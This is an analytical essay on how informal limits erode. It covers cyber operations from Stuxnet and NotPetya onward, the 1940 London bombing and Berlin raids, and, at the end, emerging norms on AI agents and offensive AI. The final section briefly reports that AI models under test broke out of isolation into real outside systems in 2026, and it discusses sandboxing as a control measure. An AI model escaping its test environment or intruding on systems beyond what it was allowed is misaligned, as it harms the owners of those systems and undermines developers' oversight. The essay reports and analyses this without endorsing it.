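Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. It made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. It also spread well beyond the plant, and by September 2010 it had infected roughly 100,000 computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. But the worm checked for the particular equipment used at Natanz and did almost nothing elsewhere.

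No other country is known to have retaliated over the stray copies of Stuxnet, so in that sense the victims contained the accident. The accident's main effect was to expose the operation. A Belarusian security company found the worm in June 2010, and researchers around the world analyzed it. Their findings explained to Iran why its centrifuges had been failing and showed everyone else that code could destroy industrial machinery.

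From late 2011 to 2013, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards flooded the websites of 46 American companies, mostly banks, with traffic. In August 2012 an attack that American officials attributed to Iran wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Many analysts see these attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet. If so, Iran was responding to the sabotage rather than the accidental spread, and it took more than a year to respond. But Western governments were also tightening sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports at the time, and other malicious software had struck Iran's own oil ministry in April 2012. These events explain the choice of banks and an oil company just as well as Stuxnet does.

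The episode stayed far short of war, but it began with an attack on a nuclear plant and ended with attacks on commercial banks and a third country's oil company.

### NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers put destructive code into an update for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. The code, which became known as NotPetya, looked like ransomware, but paying did not recover the data. It spread automatically through company networks, so a multinational with one office in Ukraine could lose computers everywhere. Its victims included Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests that the hackers did not intend all the damage. But they had built a program that they could not call back, so its spread is better described as recklessness than as bad luck.

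The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck reported about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Losses at three other large victims, Saint-Gobain, Mondelez and Reckitt Benckiser, bring the reported total to about $2.3 billion. More than three quarters of the official total therefore depends on estimates of losses at other companies.

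Governments responded to NotPetya slowly and with restraint. The United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. The United States imposed sanctions the following month and charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020. No government is known to have responded with a similar attack. NotPetya is a serious counterexample to the view that an error will set off a cycle of retaliation, since the damage was enormous and the victims included companies from several nuclear powers.

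It is less clear that the response protected any limit. Kello (2021) argues in *Cyber legalism* that Western governments have a "punishment problem", because they repeatedly warn how serious such attacks are but fail to punish them enough to stop them. A mild response can keep an accident from causing a war, but it can also teach the attacker that carelessness brings little punishment. Generous tit-for-tat has this problem when nobody knows how much a rival gains from a breach.

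### Israel and Iran in 2020

In April 2020 hackers interfered with the controls of Israeli water and sewage facilities, but operators noticed and prevented serious harm. Western officials quoted in the press said the hackers came from Iran and had tried to raise the chlorine level in the water, which could have made people ill. Iran denied involvement. On 9 May the computers directing traffic at Iran's port of Shahid Rajaee failed, and ships and lorries queued for days. Foreign officials told reporters that Israel had caused the failure in retaliation.

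The reply was measured. It used the same kind of weapon and caused visible economic disruption but no known injuries. By Schelling's reasoning, Iran could infer something from this about where Israel wanted the limit to be. But the exchange continued. Israel reported two more attacks on small agricultural water systems that summer. In October 2021 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel and the United States stopped petrol stations across Iran from processing subsidised fuel cards.

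Both countries already had grievances from earlier covert operations, so the sequence does not establish who started the exchange. No accident is known to have played a part. The two rivals kept their cyber exchange below war, even as water systems, a port and petrol stations became targets within eighteen months.

### Whether staying below war is the right measure

Critics of the view that rivals usually contain accidents can accept nearly all the evidence for it. They object that this evidence shows whether rivals avoided war, not whether they kept to earlier limits. If each operation is small but affects something that states previously left alone, those limits will loosen even if every reply is proportionate.

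The second version of the dataset gives this objection some support. It contains 115 incidents at severity level four, 117 per cent more than the first, while the total rose from 266 to 433. Level-four incidents therefore grew from about 20 per cent of the total to 27 per cent. Some of the increase may come from better searching rather than changes in behaviour, because the researchers rebuilt the dataset as well as adding four years. The figures are consistent with slow growth in the middle of the scale and a firm limit near the top.

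Another sign comes from *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026), which studied 1,090 players across 394 games of Tantalus. Each player chose an action, saw any threats from other players, and could then change the action before carrying it out. The researchers could therefore see when a threat made a player abandon a planned attack, which is nearly impossible to observe with real governments. Threats worked about as well against cyber operations as against conventional attacks, but players made them far less often when they expected a cyber operation, apparently because they thought such operations were inevitable. That attitude helps avoid escalation, but it also weakens any norm against cyber operations, because a norm depends on people objecting when someone breaks it.

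### The UN norms and the attacks on infrastructure

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations. Under one, states should not carry out cyber operations that violate international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Under another, they should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms. In 2021 a working group open to every member state endorsed them again, and a smaller group of experts explained them in more detail.

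In December 2015, the month the General Assembly acted, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Ukraine and the United States blamed Russia. Hackers cut power in Kyiv a year later, and the NotPetya attack followed in 2017. States reaffirmed the norms in 2021 after years of well-publicised breaches. It is therefore hard to say that the norms eroded, because there may never have been a firm expectation that states would obey them.

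The wording also leaves large gaps. A state can call damage unintended, as Russia might have done over NotPetya if it had admitted responsibility. A state can also enter a system without damaging it. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks in the United States, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt those services in a future crisis. China denied the accusation. In 2019 American officials told reporters that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, but Trump denied it.

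Such preparations may deter an attack, as a missile in its silo does, but they also make accidents more dangerous. A hacker who accidentally breaks a water system while trying only to keep access to it has crossed the limit, and the victim has good reason to think the attack has begun.

Attacks on infrastructure were not unusual before this. START (2020), a research centre on terrorism at the University of Maryland, counted 130 disruptive cyber incidents against critical infrastructure worldwide between January 2009 and November 2019, about one a month, though states were not responsible for all of them.

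Some victims still object, and act as if the attacker has broken a rule that matters. In 2022 Iran attacked Albanian government computer systems because Albania was sheltering an Iranian opposition group. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's promise of collective defence.

### The understanding between Washington and Beijing

In September 2015, the American and Chinese presidents made a narrower promise that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. Ordinary spying remained acceptable. Valeriano and Jensen describe the agreement as part of a wider American response to Chinese hacking that also included covert retaliation.

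Intrusions by Chinese groups fell sharply, but the security company FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. American criminal charges against Chinese officers and a reorganisation of China's armed forces may have mattered as much as the promise did. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it, and prosecutors charged two hackers with stealing from technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security.

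The breakdown came as the two countries entered a trade war and their relations worsened generally, and no accident or act of retaliation in cyberspace explains it. That timing fits better with the view that states abandon a limit when they have less to gain by keeping it. The promise was also hard to monitor because whether a theft broke it depended on the theft's purpose. An outsider who finds that hackers have copied an aircraft design can't easily tell whether it will go to an air force or a manufacturer.

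### The American policy of persistent engagement

A 2012 directive from President Obama required officials from several agencies to review offensive cyber operations before approval, and aimed to keep their effects limited and non-lethal. The United States loosened these controls in 2018. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted a policy that became known as persistent engagement, under which its personnel would operate continually in foreign networks to disrupt hostile activity before it reached the United States. In August President Trump gave the military more freedom to launch such operations. A year earlier, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, Trump had complained that his adviser's cyber plans were going to get him into a war.

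Supporters of "defending forward" argued that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had been exploiting American restraint for years. In their Cato Institute study, Valeriano and Jensen replied that the existing restraint was working. They expected rivals to see the policy as preparation for attack, and warned that an intrusion meant only to gather intelligence might then provoke a dangerous response.

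The evidence so far does not clearly favor either side. The dataset records no incident above level six in the first two years of the policy, and no known American operation has started a war. But the policy changed what American officials would openly defend. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the administration was considering another cyber attack on Iran in response to a drone strike on Saudi oil facilities, and contrasted this with the Obama administration's preference for sanctions and indictments. By 2023 the Defense Department was saying in its published strategy that cyber capabilities held in reserve do little to deter by themselves.

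Open justification is one sign of norm erosion, and here it came from the United States, the most powerful state in the field. It was responding to years of intrusions rather than to one accident. Like the wartime navies, it said that the other side had stopped observing the rule first.

### Hackers whom governments tolerate

Hacktivists, who attack computers for political causes, are some of the clearest examples of attackers widening their targets. Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues (2025) trace in *From Protest to Power Plant* how groups that once opposed governments began to support them. Since 2022 some have moved from blocking websites to attacking the equipment that runs factories and public services.

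In June 2022 an apparently pro-Israel group calling itself Predatory Sparrow damaged equipment at three Iranian steel companies. It said it had warned the emergency services and taken care not to hurt anyone. In 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, attacked Israeli-made industrial controllers wherever it found them. One facility had to switch to manual operation, and another could not supply water to 180 customers for two days. In 2024 a pro-Ukrainian group claimed to have interfered with Russian power plants, but nobody has confirmed this.

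Predatory Sparrow's warning suggests that it still recognised a limit on harming civilians. In other respects, hacker groups have changed markedly since the late 1990s, when several of the best-known jointly condemned a group called Legion of the Underground for declaring a cyber war on Iraq and China. Today's groups announce their attacks and name the side they are fighting for.

They also make accidents harder to contain. A government may encourage such a group, ignore it or secretly direct it, and the victim often can't tell which. If the hackers go further than their government wanted, it can disown them, but it could also disown an attack it had ordered. The German army at Jaslo could believe that the Polish high command had not approved the use of gas. Rivals have little reason to believe the same of a state that regularly hides behind volunteers.

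### Cyber norms in late 2026

*AI gives government hackers a dangerous edge* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery shops in one night in the autumn of 2026, spoiling the food. The attacks also affected French blood banks. A former senior FBI official called Russia a reasonable first suspect, while others suggested links to Iran. American investigators also suspected Iran of interfering with freezers on military bases that summer. None of these attributions is settled, and an unexplained intrusion could now also be the work of an AI agent that nobody ordered to break in.

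The formal norms have survived. No major power has renounced the 2015 list of norms, and in July 2025 UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber security, which was to begin work in 2026. Governments accused of attacking civilian services usually deny it. They may only be trying to avoid retaliation, but they would have less need to deny it if everyone considered such attacks legitimate.

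States still seem very reluctant to use cyber operations to kill large numbers of people or cause lasting damage to a whole country. But the expectation that they will leave power, water, food and medical services alone is much weaker, if it was ever strong. Errors such as the spread of Stuxnet and NotPetya did not produce the rapid exchanges of retaliation that many feared. The range of targets widened mostly through deliberate operations, each too small for the victim to risk a war over.

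## What ended restraint on bombing cities in 1940

Germany bombed London by mistake on 24 August 1940. Unlike the limits on cyber operations, the limit on bombing cities seems to have collapsed within two weeks of this single error, which Lamberth and Scharre link to the Blitz through the British raid on Berlin.

Popular histories often suggest that a navigation error saved Britain as well as starting the Blitz. According to The Past's *The Battle of Britain*, the German air force was about to defeat the RAF when the stray bombs fell. The raids on Berlin then enraged Hitler, who switched his bombers from British airfields to London.

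These events did happen in this order, but they came late in a longer sequence:

| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | German aircraft bombed Warsaw | British bombers dropped only leaflets on German cities |
| 10 May 1940 | German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake | Germany blamed the Allies but did not bomb British cities |
| 11–12 May | The RAF bombed Mönchengladbach in western Germany | No German reply in kind |
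| 14 May | German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam | The next day Britain approved attacks on German industry |
| 15 May to late August | The RAF bombed targets in or near German towns | No German campaign against London |
| 24 August | About twelve German aircraft bombed London by mistake | Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next night |
| 25–31 August | The RAF raided Berlin four times | Germany began mass raids on London on 7 September |

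Two of these incidents were certainly accidents, and the bombings of Mönchengladbach and Rotterdam may have been partly accidental. The responses differed so much that accidents alone can't explain what happened next.

### From Warsaw to the British decision of 15 May

When the war began, Britain pledged to bomb only military objectives in the narrowest sense. *The Bombers and the Bombed*, Shepherd Express' review of Richard Overy's book of that name, reports that in August 1939 the British military considered it "clearly illegal" to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a legitimate target.

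The fullest study of how the pledges on bombing broke down is *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), written at RAND for the US Air Force. It describes how the British Cabinet decided in October 1939 not to be the first to "take the gloves off" while Britain's air force was weaker than Germany's. The Cabinet would consider bombing industry in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, only if Germany invaded Belgium or killed large numbers of civilians from the air in an Allied country. The bombing of Warsaw had apparently not met the second condition, although Poland was Britain's ally. Germany treated Warsaw as a defended city and therefore a lawful target.

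On 10 May 1940, the day Germany invaded Belgium and the Netherlands, German aircraft lost their way and bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. German propaganda called it a massacre of children and for years cited it as proof that the Allies had started the bombing of civilians. The claim gave Germany an excuse to bomb British cities, and the German public believed it, but Germany did not use the excuse that summer.

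The RAF raided Mönchengladbach the following night, while ministers were still debating whether to allow such attacks. Legro thinks the raid may have been an accident. He also cites the historian H. W. Koch, who speculated that Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, acted without permission. Legro considers the evidence inconclusive. When the air minister mentioned similar raids at a Cabinet meeting on 15 May, his colleagues showed little irritation, so they may have approved some limited operations by then.

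Rotterdam had a greater effect on British policy. On 14 May the German commander outside the city, General Schmidt, asked for dive bombers to attack the Dutch positions, then tried to call them off because a surrender was close. Larger bombers arrived instead. Schmidt's troops fired flares to warn them away, but at least half the crews missed or ignored the signal. Schmidt later apologised to the Dutch commander. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, and Albert Kesselring, who commanded the bombers, said they hadn't known about the negotiations, but Sallagar thinks they were probably lying.

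Reports reaching London put civilian casualties at 30,000, but Sallagar gives the real number of deaths as 980. On 15 May the Cabinet approved attacks on industrial targets in the Ruhr. Almost 100 bombers left that night, but they did very little damage.

Rotterdam is a better example than London of a misread incident causing escalation. British ministers thought Hitler had deliberately destroyed a city and would soon do the same to theirs, and they acted within a day. But Sallagar also lists other reasons for the decision. German forces had broken through the French defences at Sedan, the invasion of Belgium had met one of the Cabinet's conditions, and Winston Churchill, who became prime minister on 10 May, was more aggressive than his predecessor. Britain's official historians agree that Rotterdam triggered the decision, but Sallagar thinks the Cabinet would have made it sooner or later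 anyway.

He considers it the last clear threshold Britain crossed. The new rules allowed attacks on targets "as closely related as possible" to military establishments, which left much more room for interpretation than the old ones. He argues that ministers didn't realise how serious a step this was because they believed they could stop the escalation whenever they chose.

### Why Hitler did not reply that summer

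In OUPblog's *The Battle of Britain and the Blitz*, Overy writes that after raiding Mönchengladbach, the RAF attacked targets in or near German towns every night conditions allowed. He therefore calls it a myth that Germany started the bombing war. This is fair for the war between Britain and Germany, but it leaves out Germany's bombing of Warsaw and Rotterdam.

Göring wanted revenge for these raids, but Hitler dismissed the idea. According to one of his generals, Hitler supposed that somebody in Britain had panicked during the defeat in France, or that the RAF was acting without the Cabinet's permission. In fact, the Cabinet had approved the campaign. Hitler apparently mistook a policy for an accident, the reverse of the mistake rivals are expected to make, and German restraint lasted longer as a result.

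Legro attributes Germany's lack of retaliation to its air force's beliefs about war. The air force's plans gave priority to destroying enemy air power, then to helping the army and navy, and only then to bombing the enemy's economy. The air force also required its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range bombing. Because there was no strong lobby for attacking cities, Hitler could easily choose not to retaliate for the British raids.

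Sallagar puts more weight on Hitler's aims. Hitler hoped that Britain would make peace after the fall of France, and he wanted to turn against the Soviet Union. Legro objects that German restraint continued after July, when it was clear that Britain would fight on. But this doesn't refute Sallagar, who also thinks that Hitler was saving attacks on civilians for the end. Hitler saw them as a final blow that might make an almost defeated country surrender. Because the timing mattered, he reserved the decision on "terror attacks" to himself in his directive of 1 August.

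Lamberth and Scharre offer a third motive, fear that Britain would bomb German cities in return. This could explain Hitler's caution at the start of the war. It is a weaker explanation for his caution in the summer of 1940, when Britain was already bombing German towns, though he may have feared a much heavier campaign.

German restraint was also narrower than "no reply in kind" suggests. In *The Rationale behind the Blitz*, Richards reports that German bombers flew over Britain on 77 of the 98 nights between 1 June and 6 September. They attacked ports, airfields and factories, and some of their bombs inevitably hit homes. By late August, the remaining restraint was mainly a limit on attacking London and a rule against bombing residential areas for their own sake.

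### What Churchill knew about the bombs on London

The crews who crossed that limit on 24 August were looking for aircraft factories at Rochester and Kingston and oil tanks at Thameshaven, about twenty miles east of London. They started fires in Bethnal Green, in the East End, and hit the City of London for the first time since 1918. Legro puts the death toll at four. According to a wartime rumour, British interference with the radio beams that guided German bombers had caused the mistake.

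Hitler had forbidden attacks on London without his permission, so he had reason to be angry with the crews. Legro's statement that Germany sent the crews to the infantry comes from a popular history by Cajus Bekker. Sallagar, citing the same page, says only that a staff officer recalled a message in which Göring threatened to send the crews' commanding officers to the infantry. Bekker gave no documentation, and nobody seems to have established whether Göring carried out the threat.

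The accident matters to the argument only if Churchill thought it was deliberate. Legro suspects that Churchill knew it wasn't. Twelve aircraft doing light damage did not look like a planned attack on a capital, and Churchill had earlier played down how many people any one German raid affected. Legro also mentions David Irving's claim that British intelligence had intercepted Hitler's order against bombing London, which Irving attributed to an interview with the wartime intelligence scientist R. V. Jones. The claim should carry almost no weight, because nobody has corroborated it and a British court found in 2000 that Irving had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence in other work.

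Sallagar believes the British must have taken the attack as deliberate. German bombers had already hit other ports, and Britain expected an imminent invasion, so an attack on London was the logical next step. This seems more likely than Legro's suspicion, but neither man cites a document showing what Churchill thought that night. Churchill recalled in his memoirs that the War Cabinet wanted "to hit back, to raise the stakes", and that he agreed. They may therefore not have looked very hard for an innocent explanation.

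### Why Britain bombed Berlin

The timing strongly suggests that Britain was retaliating, since its bombers left for Berlin the night after London was bombed. Britain sent about eight times as many aircraft as had bombed London, but most did little damage.

On 20 July, Churchill asked the RAF about bombing Berlin and gave 1 September as a planning date. Legro takes this as a sign that he might have attacked whatever Germany did. But Churchill had presented the idea as a way to answer an attack on London, and he had practical reasons to wait until September, when the nights would be longer and a new bomber, the Stirling, would be available. The July request shows that Britain had prepared a reply, which made a quick one possible, but not that Churchill would have attacked Berlin without provocation.

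Legro's explanation begins with the RAF, whose leaders had taught for twenty years that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war. Hugh Trenchard claimed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1. In the summer of 1940 RAF intelligence reported, on little evidence, that bombing was having large effects on German morale. On 25 May the chiefs of staff suggested that bombing, economic pressure and revolts in occupied countries might defeat Germany. By 8 July Churchill was writing that only an "exterminating attack" by heavy bombers could bring Hitler down. Legro thinks Churchill got this belief from the RAF, since he had previously doubted that bombing civilians could decide a war.

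Churchill's earlier views on bombing were mixed. According to *Churchill and Bombing Policy* (Gilbert, 2021), he told the War Cabinet in March 1918 that either side could win if it could drop 500 tons of bombs a night, instead of five, on the other's cities and factories. The RAF did not exist until the following month, so he cannot have got the idea from it. He was sceptical again in 1939. His views seem to have changed with Britain's circumstances, and in July 1940 Britain had no army on the continent and few ways to hurt Germany other than bombing.

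Bomber Command would also have preferred an easier target than Berlin, which was near the limit of its aircraft's range. RAF doctrine helps explain why Britain had a bomber force and wanted to use it against Germany, but anger over the bombing of London better explains the choice of Berlin on 25 August.

The political scientist George Quester suggested a more calculated motive for bombing Berlin in *Deterrence Before Hiroshima* (1966). In late August, German attacks on airfields were putting Fighter Command, the RAF's defensive force, under pressure. Churchill may have wanted to relieve the airfields by provoking Hitler into attacking London instead.

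This is what happened, and Legro suspects that is largely why the theory seems plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Sallagar objected that on 24 August Fighter Command was not yet in the trouble it would face two weeks later. Churchill had also been interested in Berlin since July, before the airfields were in danger. The theory also requires him to have expected that Hitler, who had ignored three months of raids on other towns, would abandon a winning strategy over raids on Berlin. Churchill may have welcomed the result without having planned it.

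### Why Germany turned on London

There is good evidence that the raids on Berlin affected Hitler. He had been telling Germans that Britain was beaten, and the raids made this hard to believe. He returned to Berlin on 29 August. The next day General Alfred Jodl, his chief of operations, told colleagues that Hitler had approved an all-out air attack on London. On 4 September Hitler told a mass rally that he would wipe out British cities.

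The German military had already been considering attacks on London for two months. On 30 June Jodl proposed occasional terror attacks on British cities, which Germany would announce as reprisals. The RAF had not yet bombed Berlin, but it had been bombing German towns for weeks, so Sallagar is wrong to say that Britain had given no occasion for reprisals. In mid-August a draft order for the invasion of Britain recommended a ruthless attack on London, if possible the day before the landing, so that fleeing civilians would block the roads.

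Overy considers these plans decisive. In his account, Germany had already ordered the final raids on London that were to precede the invasion. People in western Germany, tired of nights in shelters, were demanding revenge for British bombing, so the government called the first big raid a vengeance attack. Doing so had no drawback and quietened complaints at home. On this view, the long British campaign since May mattered more than the four raids on Berlin, and both mattered more to German propaganda than to German strategy.

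Göring also had military reasons for attacking London. The RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four* quotes him telling his commanders on 3 September that the RAF had fewer than a hundred fighters left and that London must be the next target. He was badly wrong about the RAF's strength, as Fighter Command had flown more than a thousand sorties (flights by single aircraft) on 30 August. But if Göring believed what he said, he had no reason to keep bombing airfields, and an attack on London would force the remaining fighters into battle.

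Sallagar's own explanation is that Hitler wanted to call off the invasion of Britain, Operation Sea Lion, without looking weak. He had threatened it loudly to frighten Britain into making peace, and the German army and navy had assembled troops and barges along the French coast, but he did not want to risk a landing against strong defences. Destroying London would draw the world's attention away from the cancellation, and it might also make Britain surrender.

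The best evidence for this is a note that Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, wrote about a meeting with Hitler on 14 September. According to the note, Germany should cancel Sea Lion only at a moment of great success in the air, to avoid losing prestige, and Hitler agreed. But the meeting took place two weeks after Hitler approved the attack, so he may have found a new use for a campaign he had begun for other reasons. No record survives of how he reached the original decision, so Sallagar's theory remains an informed guess.

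Sallagar thinks the invasion threat shows how leaders lose control of escalation. Hitler threatened invasion to avoid fighting Britain, but the threat created a problem that he solved by escalating. Sallagar thinks much of the war escalated this way, as leaders solved immediate problems without foreseeing the later effects of what they did. In his account, accidents can contribute to escalation but aren't necessary for it.

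Even on 7 September, Germany had not openly given up all limits. Hitler told Göring to concentrate on docks and public utilities, and withheld deliberate attacks on residential areas. The distinction made little difference at night, because bombers aiming at the docks were bound to hit the crowded streets around them. Overy describes the Blitz after September as largely an attempt to blockade Britain by destroying ports, food and oil stocks. The Blitz had killed 43,000 people when it ended in 1941.

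### From factories to whole cities

Britain did not simply copy Germany at this point and begin bombing German cities as such, although Churchill tried to make it do so. From September German bombers dropped large naval mines by parachute, which nobody could aim, and on 19 September Churchill proposed dropping one on a German city for each one that fell on Britain. His advisers raised moral and technical objections, and a month later he was still pressing for it without success. The public was also divided, with 46 per cent in favour of bombing German civilians and 46 per cent opposed in an early London poll cited by Overy.

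British policy changed more slowly, and mainly because of a practical problem. In December 1939, German fighters shot down so many British bombers in daylight that the RAF moved most of its bombing to night. In the dark, crews often couldn't find a factory. In October 1940 they were still assigned industrial targets in towns, but were also ordered to use many incendiaries and to keep bombing the fires so that firefighters couldn't put them out.

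The RAF did retaliate openly at least once. On 16 December 1940, a month after a German raid devastated Coventry, the RAF attacked Mannheim with orders to do as much damage as possible to the city centre. The crews reported leaving the centre in flames, but a reconnaissance photograph showed that many bombs had landed outside the target area.

More photographs came from an RAF attack on an aircraft factory in Bremen in March 1941, under a bright moon. Only a third of the bombs fell within 600 yards of the target, and fewer than a tenth hit the factory. Planners had been assuming a typical error of 300 yards. On dark nights, crews who relied on wind forecasts strayed by as much as 100 miles.

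In August 1941 David Butt, a British civil servant, reported on more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken during raids in June and July. Of the aircraft whose crews said they had attacked the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The share was one in ten over the Ruhr, two in five under a full moon, and one in fifteen with no moon. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so most crews who believed they had bombed a factory had missed an area the size of a large city.

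Britain responded by choosing a target its crews could hit, rather than stopping the campaign. On 14 February 1942 Bomber Command received a new directive to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, and its aiming points became the built-up areas of cities. Sallagar considers the directive a formal approval of what the RAF was already doing. The official historian Noble Frankland argued that the decision had already been made in April 1940, when the RAF committed itself to night bombing. From then on, Britain could bomb whole towns, return to daylight raids and accept the losses, or give up bombing Germany.

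Frankland didn't think it was practical to give up bombing. Britain had no other way to attack Germany directly, and Churchill wanted to show the United States that Britain was still fighting. Even so, Legro's theory is strongest in explaining why the RAF went on bombing, since poor accuracy explains only why it turned to cities. The RAF believed in bombing, so when the evidence showed that precise bombing had failed, it looked for larger targets before it questioned that belief.

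The Blitz made bombing Germany easier to accept. Overy told Rees, in *How important is the Blitz in the history of the war?*, that by 1941 most British people would have thought it nonsense to ask whether they should bomb Germany. They accepted civilian deaths as long as the government described the campaign as an attack on Germany's ability to fight. Opinion was more divided in the London poll, but the pollsters had asked about bombing civilians. The government said it was bombing industry, so many people could support the campaign without deciding whether they approved of its effects.

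### If no bomb had fallen on London that night

By 24 August Britain had already approved attacks on German industry, switched its bombers to night raids, and spent more than three months bombing targets in German towns. The German navigation error that night therefore caused none of these steps.

The raid on Berlin depended most on the accidental bombing of London. Without that accident, Britain would probably not have sent bombers to Berlin on 25 August, because Churchill had planned to bomb the city as a reply and Bomber Command preferred nearer targets. But the raid might have been delayed only briefly. Bombs had been falling in and around London since mid-August, according to Overy, and German bombers were over Britain on most nights. If they kept attacking factories and oil tanks near London in the dark, another crew was likely to hit the city before long.

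Sallagar and Overy both think Germany would have attacked London even if nobody had bombed Berlin, but this is less certain. Göring wanted to attack, the invasion plans called for it, and Hitler needed either to force Britain to surrender or to find a respectable way out of the landing. But Hitler had refused Göring before, and he approved the attack within days of the first raids on Berlin. Without those raids, he might have waited until just before the landing, which was then planned for 21 September. He might even have called off the invasion without attacking London, though he would have had to give up a campaign that several of his advisers believed could win the war.

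Two more weeks of attacks on airfields could have mattered a great deal, because Fighter Command was losing experienced pilots. Sallagar thinks the German air force might have won control of the air over south-eastern England in a few more weeks. The accident may therefore have affected Britain's defence more than it affected the limit on bombing cities, which it is famous for ending. The Past's claim that Germany was on the verge of victory is still too strong, since British fighters were by then flying more sorties than before and German losses were also heavy.

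Britain would very probably have moved to bombing whole cities even without the stray bombs. The move followed from night bombing, poor navigation and the decision to continue the offensive. If Germany had never bombed London, more British officials might have objected for longer, but the crews would still have been unable to find the factories.

The exaggerated report from Rotterdam may have mattered more than the bombs on London, because it reached the Cabinet while ministers were still deciding whether to bomb German industry. An accurate report might have delayed their decision, but probably not for long, since the German army was already across the Meuse and France was close to collapse.

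## Which informal norms exist on AI agents and offensive AI

Britain and Germany announced their limit on bombing cities before either broke it, so historians know which limit ended in 1940. The limits on AI are harder to identify. Companies and governments have made many promises since 2023, but a promise that nobody relies on isn't a norm, so breaking it wouldn't erode one.

An informal norm leaves three kinds of evidence. The parties regularly keep to a limit that they could gain by crossing. Each expects the others to keep to it. When someone crosses it, others object, or the offender denies the act or makes excuses. Excuses count because an offender who pleads an accident accepts that the limit applies. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in 1986, in Nicaragua v. United States. Robert Axelrod proposed a similar test for norms that year, under which a norm exists to the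 extent that people usually behave in a certain way and others often punish those who don't.

Declarations alone can mislead about which norms exist. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes between written commitments, which range from treaties to voluntary principles, and social norms, which are often unwritten and which states rarely discuss in public. The actions of armies and companies can slowly change the meaning of the commitments they have signed.

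Four limits are the likeliest candidates in late 2026:

- Developers keep AI agents under test away from real outside systems.
- Developers hold back models and research findings that would greatly help attackers.
- Humans stay in charge of decisions to use force, above all nuclear weapons.
- States don't let AI agents attack civilian infrastructure on their own.

### Keeping agents under test away from real systems

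Developers usually measure an agent's hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to outside systems. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a network, but it struggled against a well-defended network. An agent with these skills could do serious damage if the sandbox failed to contain it.

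This limit has little written basis. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, but these mainly set out which abilities require stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish such frameworks.

The companies' most prominent joint promise since then is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding" as quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Its four layers are controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, so it deals mostly with how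 a company supervises itself.

Companies normally isolate AI models during tests, and they make excuses when the isolation fails. After its models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and called the models' behaviour misaligned, rather than claiming a right to test on strangers' computers.

There is much less evidence that companies isolate their agents because they expect rivals to do the same. A developer would have good reason to keep isolating its agents even if every competitor stopped, since breaking into computers is a crime in most countries. Isolation still involves some restraint, because testing on the open internet is more realistic and needs less preparation.

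Most of the world's developers have not signed the accord, including all the Chinese ones and the many small firms that build agents from downloaded models. Violations of the accord may also go unnoticed, because a victim who sees an intruder can't tell a test from an attack. Outsiders therefore mostly depend on the developer to check its own records and publish what it finds.

### Holding back models and findings that help attackers

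In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its AI model Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave access to the model to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. In June it added 150 more organisations in fifteen countries. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

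Security researchers have long followed a similar custom with individual flaws, telling the software's maker before publishing. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI extended it to mathematics. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said the companies had restricted access to their findings on weaknesses in encryption and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

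That statement is the best evidence of a shared limit between competing AI companies, because two close rivals jointly announced the same restraint. But they did not promise to pause the research. The New York Times also reported in early December that the US National Security Agency had asked both of them to do so, and it is hard for outsiders to tell mutual restraint from government pressure.

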